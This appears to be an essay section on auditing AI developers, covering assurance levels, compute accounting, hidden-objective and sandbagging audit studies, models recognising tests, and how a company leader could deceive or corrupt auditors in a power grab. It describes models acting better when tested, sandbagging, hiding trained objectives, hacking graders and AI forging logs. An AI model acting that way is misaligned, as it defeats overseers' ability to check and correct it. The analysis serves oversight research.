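| AAL-3 | Several years | All models and training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
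| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, tests of the hardware, short-notice inspections, several independent teams | That nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks | Possibly late 2027 |

Audits at the two lower levels can find mistakes, sloppy work and gaps between a company's policy and its practice, but they are "less likely to be able to detect fraud", by which Brundage and colleagues mean intentional deception. An AAL-2 audit therefore offers less assurance than an ordinary financial audit, which has to look for material fraud, and Wirecard passed audits of that kind for years.

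AAL-3 should detect most concealment, and AAL-4 is meant to be reliable even against a rich and determined cheat. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that neither was technically or organisationally feasible. Their estimates of when each would become feasible depended on large investments beginning soon. They very roughly estimated the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2 and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. These sums are small for a company that spends billions on computing, so money is probably less of an obstacle than technology and secrecy.

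OpenAI's agreements suggest that AAL-2 is arriving roughly on schedule. Apollo's four months, access to training records and conversations with staff resemble that level. But AAL-2 also covers how the company makes decisions and secures its systems, while the first assessments at OpenAI concentrate on the models and their safeguards. No published audit appears to have reached AAL-3 or AAL-4 by the end of November 2026.

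### What an AI auditor can check with outsiders

Even at Wirecard, EY could have asked an honest bank about the missing money, but auditors of AI developers often have no such third party to ask.

A developer could leave a model off the list it gives the auditor. Large developers have many models, including unfinished versions, research experiments, copies adapted for particular customers and internal tools with more permissions than the public product. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can be right about a well-controlled flagship product and still miss a riskier system elsewhere in the company. Financial auditors have a similar problem with unrecorded debts, which they look for in later payments because lenders eventually want their money back. A hidden model would not show up this way, because nobody outside the company is owed money for it.

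Training a model uses computing power, so an auditor can look for unexplained use, a method called compute accounting. If a company's chips could have performed a certain number of calculations in a year and the listed projects account for only 70 percent of them, the auditor can ask how the company used the remaining capacity. A cloud provider could confirm how many chips the developer rented, though not necessarily what the developer did with them. If the developer owns its data centres, there is no cloud provider to ask. Brundage and colleagues say compute accounting is technically difficult, and that auditors at the lower levels will probably have to take claims about computing power on trust.

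Even good compute accounting is much better at finding large projects than small ones. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful calculations per second. A secret training run of 10^26 calculations, the size at which the Illinois law begins to apply, would occupy all of them for 29 days, which would be hard to overlook. But a person who wanted a model with a hidden loyalty could start from one the company had already trained. If changing it took 10^23 calculations, the same chips could do this in about 42 minutes.

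In a financial audit, smaller missing sums matter less. The same is not true of undisclosed computing power, because a very small training run could produce the company's most dangerous model. An AAL-3 audit is meant to rule out undisclosed runs above an agreed size, and only an AAL-4 audit is meant to find relatively small ones.

The auditor also has to know that the model they tested is the one in use. A model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, from which a computer can calculate a short digital fingerprint that changes if any weight changes. Matching fingerprints prove that two files are the same, but the auditor still needs proof that the company's machines are running that file. For a public product, an auditor can put the same questions to the audited copy and the version customers use, and compare the answers statistically. AAL-2 includes this check, but it doesn't work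 for a model that only a few insiders can access.

A model may behave differently in use even if its weights stay the same. The developer can change the instructions it receives, the tools it can operate, or the filters that block dangerous answers. Such a change takes minutes, can be made the day after an audit, and leaves the fingerprint of the weights intact. An audit of the weights alone would therefore miss it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to monitor fast-changing settings continuously.

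### Volkswagen's test-recognising software

At McKesson and ZZZZ Best, people arranged the false evidence that the auditors saw. Volkswagen sold a product that arranged it automatically.

American regulators tested new cars on rollers in a laboratory. From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected test conditions, such as a steering wheel that hardly moved. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

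Regulators could never have exposed this by repeating the official test, however often or carefully they did it. Researchers at West Virginia University found the problem by driving cars fitted with measuring equipment on ordinary roads. Their results, published in May 2014, showed that one Volkswagen emitted up to 35 times the limit. For more than a year afterwards, the company told regulators that technical faults explained the difference. It admitted the truth in September 2015, when regulators were threatening not to approve its 2016 models.

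Volkswagen did not have to recruit anyone at the test laboratory, but it did need engineers to write and maintain the software. Some employees later went to prison. An employee who knew about the cheating helped expose it in August 2015 when he told Californian regulators, against his managers' instructions, that the cars behaved differently in tests, according to the facts Volkswagen accepted when it pleaded guilty in 2017.

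A regulator who had read the software could also have discovered the trick. In 2017, Contag and colleagues extracted the code from Volkswagen's engine computers and found the part that detected emissions tests. An AI model is harder to inspect. Its behaviour depends on billions of weights that developers set by training rather than on written rules, and researchers can only partly work out what the weights do.

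A model may mislead its auditors because someone trained it to, and that person is then a helper like Volkswagen's engineers. It might also learn to do this during training without anyone intending it. The developer's managers could then give an auditor honest answers about a model that had deceived them too.

### Searching a model for a hidden objective

The best-known test of whether auditors could find such a model is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published in March 2025. The researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked other people to find out what it was.

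Developers often train AI models using a reward model, a second program that scores the answers. Marks and colleagues wrote fictional documents in which reward models had 52 odd preferences, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and trained an AI model on these documents. They then taught the model to act on some of the preferences. It also began to act on others that it had only read about, which suggested that it had acquired a general aim of pleasing the reward model. Finally, they trained it not to admit this aim when asked.

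Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three of them could examine its weights and search its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. Their methods included trick questions and tools for interpreting the model's internal workings, but the training data were especially useful because they contained the fictional documents. The fourth team could only question the model, much as a customer or an AAL-1 auditor would, and did not find the objective.

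The result favours deep access, but four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access helps. The teams also knew there was something to find, and the people who built the model gave them its true training data. A real auditor might lack these advantages. A developer's leader who wanted to hide a loyalty in a model would have reason to withhold the training data that would reveal it.

Larger studies since then suggest that auditors' success varies a great deal. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some secretly favoured a particular country, and none revealed its hidden behaviour when asked directly. An AI investigator tried to identify each model's behaviour. The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Tools for looking inside the models sometimes helped, but the investigator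 did best with tools that only let it question them. More access therefore doesn't necessarily make an auditor more successful, at least when the auditor is an AI system that may use the extra tools badly.

In a UK AI Security Institute experiment described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor et al., 2025), one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately did badly on certain tests. A second team could not reliably tell these from the honest models. A little extra training on the test tasks brought out the hidden ability, but it also improved some of the honest models, so a better score did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. An auditor could still use this training to measure how dangerous a model might be, without knowing whether anyone had tried to hide its abilities.

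In all these experiments, researchers had planted the faults in the models. Real faults might be easier to find, because nobody has trained the model to hide them, or harder, because a patient insider could spend longer on concealment than a research team did. No experiment tested whether auditors could find a model's loyalty to a particular boss in a working AI company.

### Models that recognise tests

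Volkswagen's engineers had to program the software to recognise a test, but today's AI models can often recognise one without anyone having planned it. Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models about 1,000 records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with about 92 percent for people. Newer models are probably better at this.

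There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In September 2025, Apollo and OpenAI reported on training meant to stop models from acting covertly against their instructions. In tests of OpenAI's o3 model, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But after training, the model's outputs also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and it behaved better in those cases. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

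According to Anthropic's published report on Claude Opus 4.6, a model it released in February 2026, the evaluator Apollo examined an early version but declined to give a formal assessment. Because the model so often mentioned that it seemed to be in a test, Apollo thought it could learn little without much more work. A financial auditor may likewise decline to give an opinion.

Auditors of accounts rely on sampling, which can expose fraud because a fake invoice stays fake when the auditor picks it. Sampling is less reliable for a model that can recognise tests, because it may behave differently in them. Suppose a model would do something harmful in 10 percent of real tasks. If it recognised none of the tests, an auditor who ran 200 realistic ones would almost certainly see the harmful behaviour. If it recognised 90 percent of the tests and behaved well in those, only 1 percent of tests would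 reveal the problem, and there would be a 13 percent chance that none of the 200 did. If it recognised every test and behaved well in all of them, running more tests would not reveal the problem.

Auditors can do what the West Virginia researchers did and observe the model in real use. According to thezvi, Apollo's assessment will examine several claims, including that OpenAI's models have not tried to undermine their developers during internal work. Checking that claim requires records of what the models did when nobody was testing them, and OpenAI keeps those records and could edit them. Researchers can also interfere with the part of a model that seems to register when it is being tested. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, so the ordinary tests had made it look slightly better than it was. An outside auditor would need access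 to the model's weights to repeat that experiment.

### Whether an audit would expose a leader's plan

Auditors might find every dangerous model in a company and still miss its chief executive's plan to misuse one. To detect a dangerous model, they have to learn what it can do and how it behaves, but they may find nothing wrong with a model that someone plans to misuse. Detecting the plan requires learning what particular people intend.

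Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar described three ways in which AI could help a few people seize power, and an audit would be more likely to detect some than others. A model could have a secret loyalty, which is the kind of thing the auditing experiments test for, so an audit with deep access might find it. A model could simply obey the company's leaders, in which case nothing is hidden in the model and the auditor may regard its obedience as normal. A few people could have exclusive access to a powerful model, in which case the evidence is in the company's access records and testing the model would not reveal it.

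The rules written so far mostly concern the model. The Illinois General Assembly defined catastrophic risk as mass casualties or very large losses that occur when a model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. This definition would not cover a chief executive who personally directed an obedient model to help seize power, unless the plan involved one of those weapons. The developer's framework must also describe how it protects unreleased models from unauthorised changes by insiders, but a change ordered by the chief executive may count as authorised under the company's own rules.

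The White House accord has a similar gap. It calls for controls that make the technology behave as its developers intend, and a model that helps its developer's leaders take power would be behaving as intended. Brundage and colleagues propose broader categories of risk, including misuse by malicious people and sabotage of AI systems, without excluding acts by the company's own executives. They also want auditors to examine how the company makes decisions.

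An auditor with that wider task could find some signs of a plan. At AAL-2, they could read records of important decisions and interview employees from several departments. At AAL-3, they would also see relevant internal messages and could examine any decision they chose. They might learn that one executive could use a powerful model without anyone else seeing the logs, or had overruled the security team. The auditor can report these facts about controls without proving what the executive wants.

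A plan to seize power may leave no record. Wirecard's managers had to produce false accounts every year, so EY always had something false to find. A usurper who has not yet acted may have falsified nothing, and their plan may exist only in a few private conversations. If the usurper plans with AI models, the models' logs could contain the plan, but only if the usurper does not control the logs.

Some of the evidence would also have an innocent explanation. Developers keep versions of their models that refuse no requests, to measure how dangerous a model could be if its safeguards failed. An auditor who finds such a version can test what it can do, but the test won't show whether an executive is keeping it for research or to use in a coup.

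## When a power grab would need the auditor's knowing help

Suppose the head of an AI developer plans to seize power using one of the company's models, and outside auditors have access to the company. There are two opposite views of how much the auditors would hinder the plan.

On one view, every auditor with real access is another person the usurper must win over or keep quiet. The usurper can promote or dismiss employees, but an auditor has a different employer, colleagues outside the company and a reputation to protect. An audit also makes it harder for employees to stay silent. An engineer who notices something odd in the access logs might say nothing until an auditor asks about it. The engineer must then tell the truth or lie, and knowingly lying would make the engineer one of the usurper's recruits. The audit also gives employees with doubts an outsider to tell, which could be one of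 its most useful effects.

On the other view, the auditors are only targets of deception. They see the records, models and staff that the company shows them, and EY's experience at Wirecard suggests that false evidence can satisfy experienced auditors for years. A clean report might even help the usurper. The president of McKesson & Robbins used his auditors' work to win over bankers, and a usurper could likewise tell a worried director or engineer that outside experts had examined the company and found nothing wrong. People who might have refused to help would then carry on, leaving the usurper with fewer people to persuade than if there had been no audit.

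The history of accounting fraud gives some support to each view, but a power grab differs from a fraud in several relevant ways.

### How long the secret has to last

An accounting fraud usually has to survive every audit for as long as the company exists, but someone attempting a power grab needs secrecy only until discovery could no longer stop them. If audits take place every March, a plan that begins in April and succeeds in October is over before the next audit.

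Fast progress in AI makes this worse. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. An auditor who examined a company's best model in spring may know little about what the company's leaders can do with its best model in autumn. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and want them to expire automatically when an important assumption stops being true.

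A usurper with exclusive access to a very powerful model might need only months to seize power. One who gave models a secret loyalty might have to wait years for an army or civil service to depend on them. That slower plan resembles an accounting fraud, because the loyalty would have to go undetected by every tester in the meantime.

### AI in place of human helpers

Coster needed his brothers to run the dummy firms in the McKesson fraud, and HealthSouth needed accounting staff to record thousands of small false entries. AI could do much of this work. It could write months of consistent access logs, emails and meeting notes, and draft answers to an auditor's questions that match them. Fewer employees would then have to know about the deception, so fewer could report it, as Weston Smith did at HealthSouth.

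AI agents have already tried to hack the "grader" that judged their performance. Anthropic's chief executive describes OpenAI's agents doing this during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). But those agents were not forging records for a human boss, and nobody has shown that AI could deceive a team of auditors for months.

An AI system might also refuse to help, make a mistake, or leave a record of its instructions where the usurper cannot delete it. The usurper might then need help from a human engineer to remove the model's safeguards or edit the logs. Auditors can use AI too, for instance to search millions of records for contradictions.

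### Six months of deception, with and without helpers

The model of a fraudster's choice between corrupting and deceiving auditors can also be applied to a usurper. In an invented example, the head of a developer wants to use an unrestricted AI model for six months while telling the auditors that only safety researchers use it. Deceiving them requires one helper to edit the access logs and another to run the research project that supposedly explains the model's use. Corrupting the audit would instead require recruiting four evaluators. Each person the usurper approaches has an assumed 10 percent chance of exposing the plan.

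The accounting studies suggested that auditors have at most about a 16 percent chance of catching a given fraud each year. Nobody knows the figure for AI audits, so the table also shows a much more searching audit, with a 50 percent chance. With two helpers and the lower figure, for example, deception succeeds with probability

0.9^2 × (1 − 0.16)^0.5 = 74%

| The usurper's plan | Chance of success if the yearly chance of detection is 16% | If it is 50% |
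|---|---|---|
| Corrupt four auditors | 66% | 66% |
| Deceive them with two human helpers | 74% | 57% |
| Deceive them with AI and no human helpers | 92% | 71% |

Deception is the better plan with two helpers if the yearly chance of detection is below 34 percent, and with no helpers if it is below 57 percent.

At the lower detection rate, the audit reduces the usurper's chance of success by 26 percentage points if deception takes two people, but by only 8 points if AI does the forging, because most of the protection in the first case comes from the risk that a helper will talk.

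The better plan depends on the invented numbers. If the usurper chooses people loyal enough that each has only a 2 percent chance of exposing the plan, corrupting four auditors succeeds 92 percent of the time, about as often as deceiving the weaker audit without helpers. If the yearly chance of detection is 80 percent, deception without helpers succeeds only 45 percent of the time, and the usurper would do better to try to corrupt the auditors. An AI forger with a 20 percent chance of giving itself away is about as risky for the usurper as the two people it replaced.

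Other conclusions don't depend on the numbers. Shortening the plan, or replacing human helpers with an AI less likely to expose it, makes it safer to deceive the auditor but not to corrupt them. If AI does all the forging, an audit forces the usurper to recruit someone only if it is good enough to make deceiving the auditor a worse choice than corrupting them. A weaker audit might still catch the usurper.

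### When the usurper runs the government

A head of government may be able to remove an auditor instead of corrupting or deceiving them, as a case unrelated to AI shows. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who audit and investigate federal agencies, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. That September, a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials.

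A usurper in government could also classify an AI project as secret, which would force out auditors without security clearance, or forbid auditors to publish. Officials would have to issue and enforce these orders, but each order might look routine to the official who carries it out. Openly dismissing an auditor, however, warns lawmakers, judges and soldiers that there may be something to hide, so a usurper who expects them to resist would still have reason to prefer to deceive the auditor.

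### Reporting compared with signing off

An auditor's report stops a power grab only if somebody acts on it. EY's refusal to approve Wirecard's accounts mattered because lenders wanted audited accounts. A chief executive who uses a model inside the company to seize power doesn't need a lender's approval.

Outside evaluators sometimes publicly disagree with the AI developers they evaluate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR could publish that view but had no power to make Anthropic adopt it.

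When an auditor's only power is to report, a usurper has to silence the auditor only if the report would reach someone able and willing to stop the plan in time. That might be a board that can dismiss the chief executive, a regulator that can shut down a data centre, or employees who would stop work.

A required sign-off is stronger because the plan cannot go ahead without it. Suppose a company's most powerful model runs only when both an executive and an outside evaluator approve the task. If the evaluator can see that the task is part of a coup, the executive has to recruit them or give up. But if the evaluator sees only "security research, project 41" and a summary the company wrote, they may approve the task in good faith, so the executive would have to deceive them but not recruit them.

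Andersen's approvals differed in the same way. Enron needed the auditors' cooperation for the prepays, which they understood, but not for Chewco, whose cash reserve they had not seen.

The evaluator needs the actual instructions to the model, a list of the tools it can use, and a record of what it does afterwards to see what they are approving. They also need enough time, because an evaluator who spends one minute on each of 400 requests a day will work for nearly seven hours without studying any of them. The sign-off must also cover every copy of the model, or the executive can run another copy on machines where approval isn't required.

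### Evidence from outside the developer's control

The best model for making deception harder is AS 2310, the confirmation standard that the PCAOB adopted in September 2023. It applies to audits of financial years that end on or after June 15, 2025. It requires auditors to check cash directly with whoever holds it. Auditors sometimes ask customers to reply only if they disagree with a figure, but under the new standard such requests are not enough evidence by themselves.

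An AI auditor who followed the same approach would choose which data centres and dates to check, find the cloud provider's contact details without the developer's help, and get the usage records directly from the provider instead of accepting a copy forwarded by the developer. They would not treat an unanswered question as agreement.

Current reviews rely much more on the company. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it had information that few outsiders had, but all its non-public evidence came from Anthropic or its staff, through internal documents, written answers to METR's questions and interviews with key employees. A financial auditor who checked a bank balance using only what the company and its staff supplied would be repeating EY's mistake.

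Even a cloud provider's records usually don't show what an executive asked a model to do. To check that, someone has to create a record outside the company as events happen. For example, the developer could send an outside custodian a digital fingerprint of its access logs every hour. If someone edited March's logs in June, the edited logs would not match the fingerprint sent in March. The custodian would not have to read the logs, so the company could keep their contents secret.

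This would not catch a usurper who put false entries in the logs from the start. But they would have to invent those entries before knowing what the auditors would ask, and could not correct them later without being detected. For this to work, the logging system would also have to record every use of the model, and the auditor would need a way to check that it did.

Even if AI does the forging, an outside record can make human helpers necessary again. AI can forge a perfect letter from a cloud provider, but the letter is useless if the auditor asks the provider directly. The usurper then needs someone at the provider, as the Wirecard fraudsters needed people inside the Philippine banks. If three unconnected custodians each keep a copy of the fingerprints, the usurper needs someone at all three.

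Someone attempting a power grab with a powerful hacking model might alter the outside records without recruiting anyone. Evaluators are potential targets too. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models and later probed its systems, though METR believed the attackers had not reached any sensitive information.

### Payment, assignment and rotation

Auditors would also be harder to corrupt if AI developers paid into a central fund and an independent body assigned the auditors at random, as in the Gujarat experiment.

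If auditors are assigned at random, a usurper does not know in advance whom to corrupt. If ten teams are qualified to do the audit and the usurper has corrupted one of them, that team has only a 10 percent chance of getting the job. The usurper could wait until a team is assigned, but would then have less time to find out whether anyone on it would cooperate.

Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also want waiting periods for people who move between AI developers and audit firms, which might have slowed the movement of accountants from Andersen to Enron. And they propose a body like the PCAOB that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, so an auditor who took a bribe would risk losing every client.

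Auditors can also find other sources of money. By August 2026, METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment of the company, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. METR still depended on Anthropic for access.

Changing an audit's lead partner every five years, as American rules require, would rarely disrupt a six-month plan, but faster rotation might. Suppose a team has six evaluators and replaces one each month. A usurper who has corrupted all six would have to recruit up to six more people over half a year. If each person independently has a 10 percent chance of exposing the plan, the chance that nobody exposes it falls from 53 percent to as little as 28 percent. But the new evaluators would know the company less well, which could make them easier to deceive.

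None of these measures makes a false log easier to detect, so even an honest, well-paid and randomly chosen AI auditor still needs authentic evidence to examine.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026

The closest thing to such an audit is a new arrangement in which outside evaluators work inside an AI company. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. He admitted that in Anthropic's own reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

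Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive proposed giving evaluators desks, badges and company computers, and letting them publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Under the proposal, Anthropic could remove sensitive information but could not remove findings just because they were unfavourable. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-level access.

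As late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. The companies worried that evaluators might take secrets to a rival. One measure under discussion was to have company staff watch the evaluators at work, which would make it harder for employees to speak to them in confidence.

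### The evaluators who have started work

On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team this access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees had company equipment, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic may remove only limited kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of how its models are built.

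UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says that METR may describe what Anthropic removed and say whether it agrees with the removals. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. But METR was the only evaluator with these terms. Some others, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

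Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Accenture, a large consulting firm. Its AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. Andersen likewise had other significant business with Enron while auditing it. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no such business with the companies they assess.

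OpenAI moved more slowly, signing its agreements with Apollo and three other groups in mid-November. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough, because some of the worst risks may come from using it inside the company before then. Apollo is mainly worried about AI escaping human control, but a usurper with exclusive access would also be using a model the public had never seen.

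METR's work at Anthropic gives an idea of what deep access can produce. METR spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and about fifteen interviews. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators say they could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative.

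According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this assessment was separate from the embedded evaluators the company had promised. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the details could help other companies speed up too. That is a reasonable concern, but someone planning a power grab could give the same reason for hiding something worse. METR's right to say that evidence is missing offers some protection, because readers at least know what they have to take on trust.

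### Whether a usurper would have to recruit them

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners who rotate. Six people will miss things, but being there every day gives them many more chances to notice a plot than a yearly visit. If they had a 1 percent chance of noticing it each working day, and the days were independent, they would have about a 72 percent chance of noticing it within six months.

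The days would not be independent if the usurper kept the plot where the evaluators could not look. METR's access is roughly that of Anthropic's own risk teams, so an executive who could hide a project from those teams could probably hide it from METR without extra helpers. The evaluators would then be easy targets for deception. If they found the project, the executive would have to recruit them or act before anyone responded to their warning.

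The announced terms are voluntary, and they let METR publish but not veto how Anthropic uses its models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes that legislation include embedded evaluators. Until a law requires them, a chief executive planning to seize power could end the arrangement first, and the evaluators could do little except tell the public that the company had shut them out.
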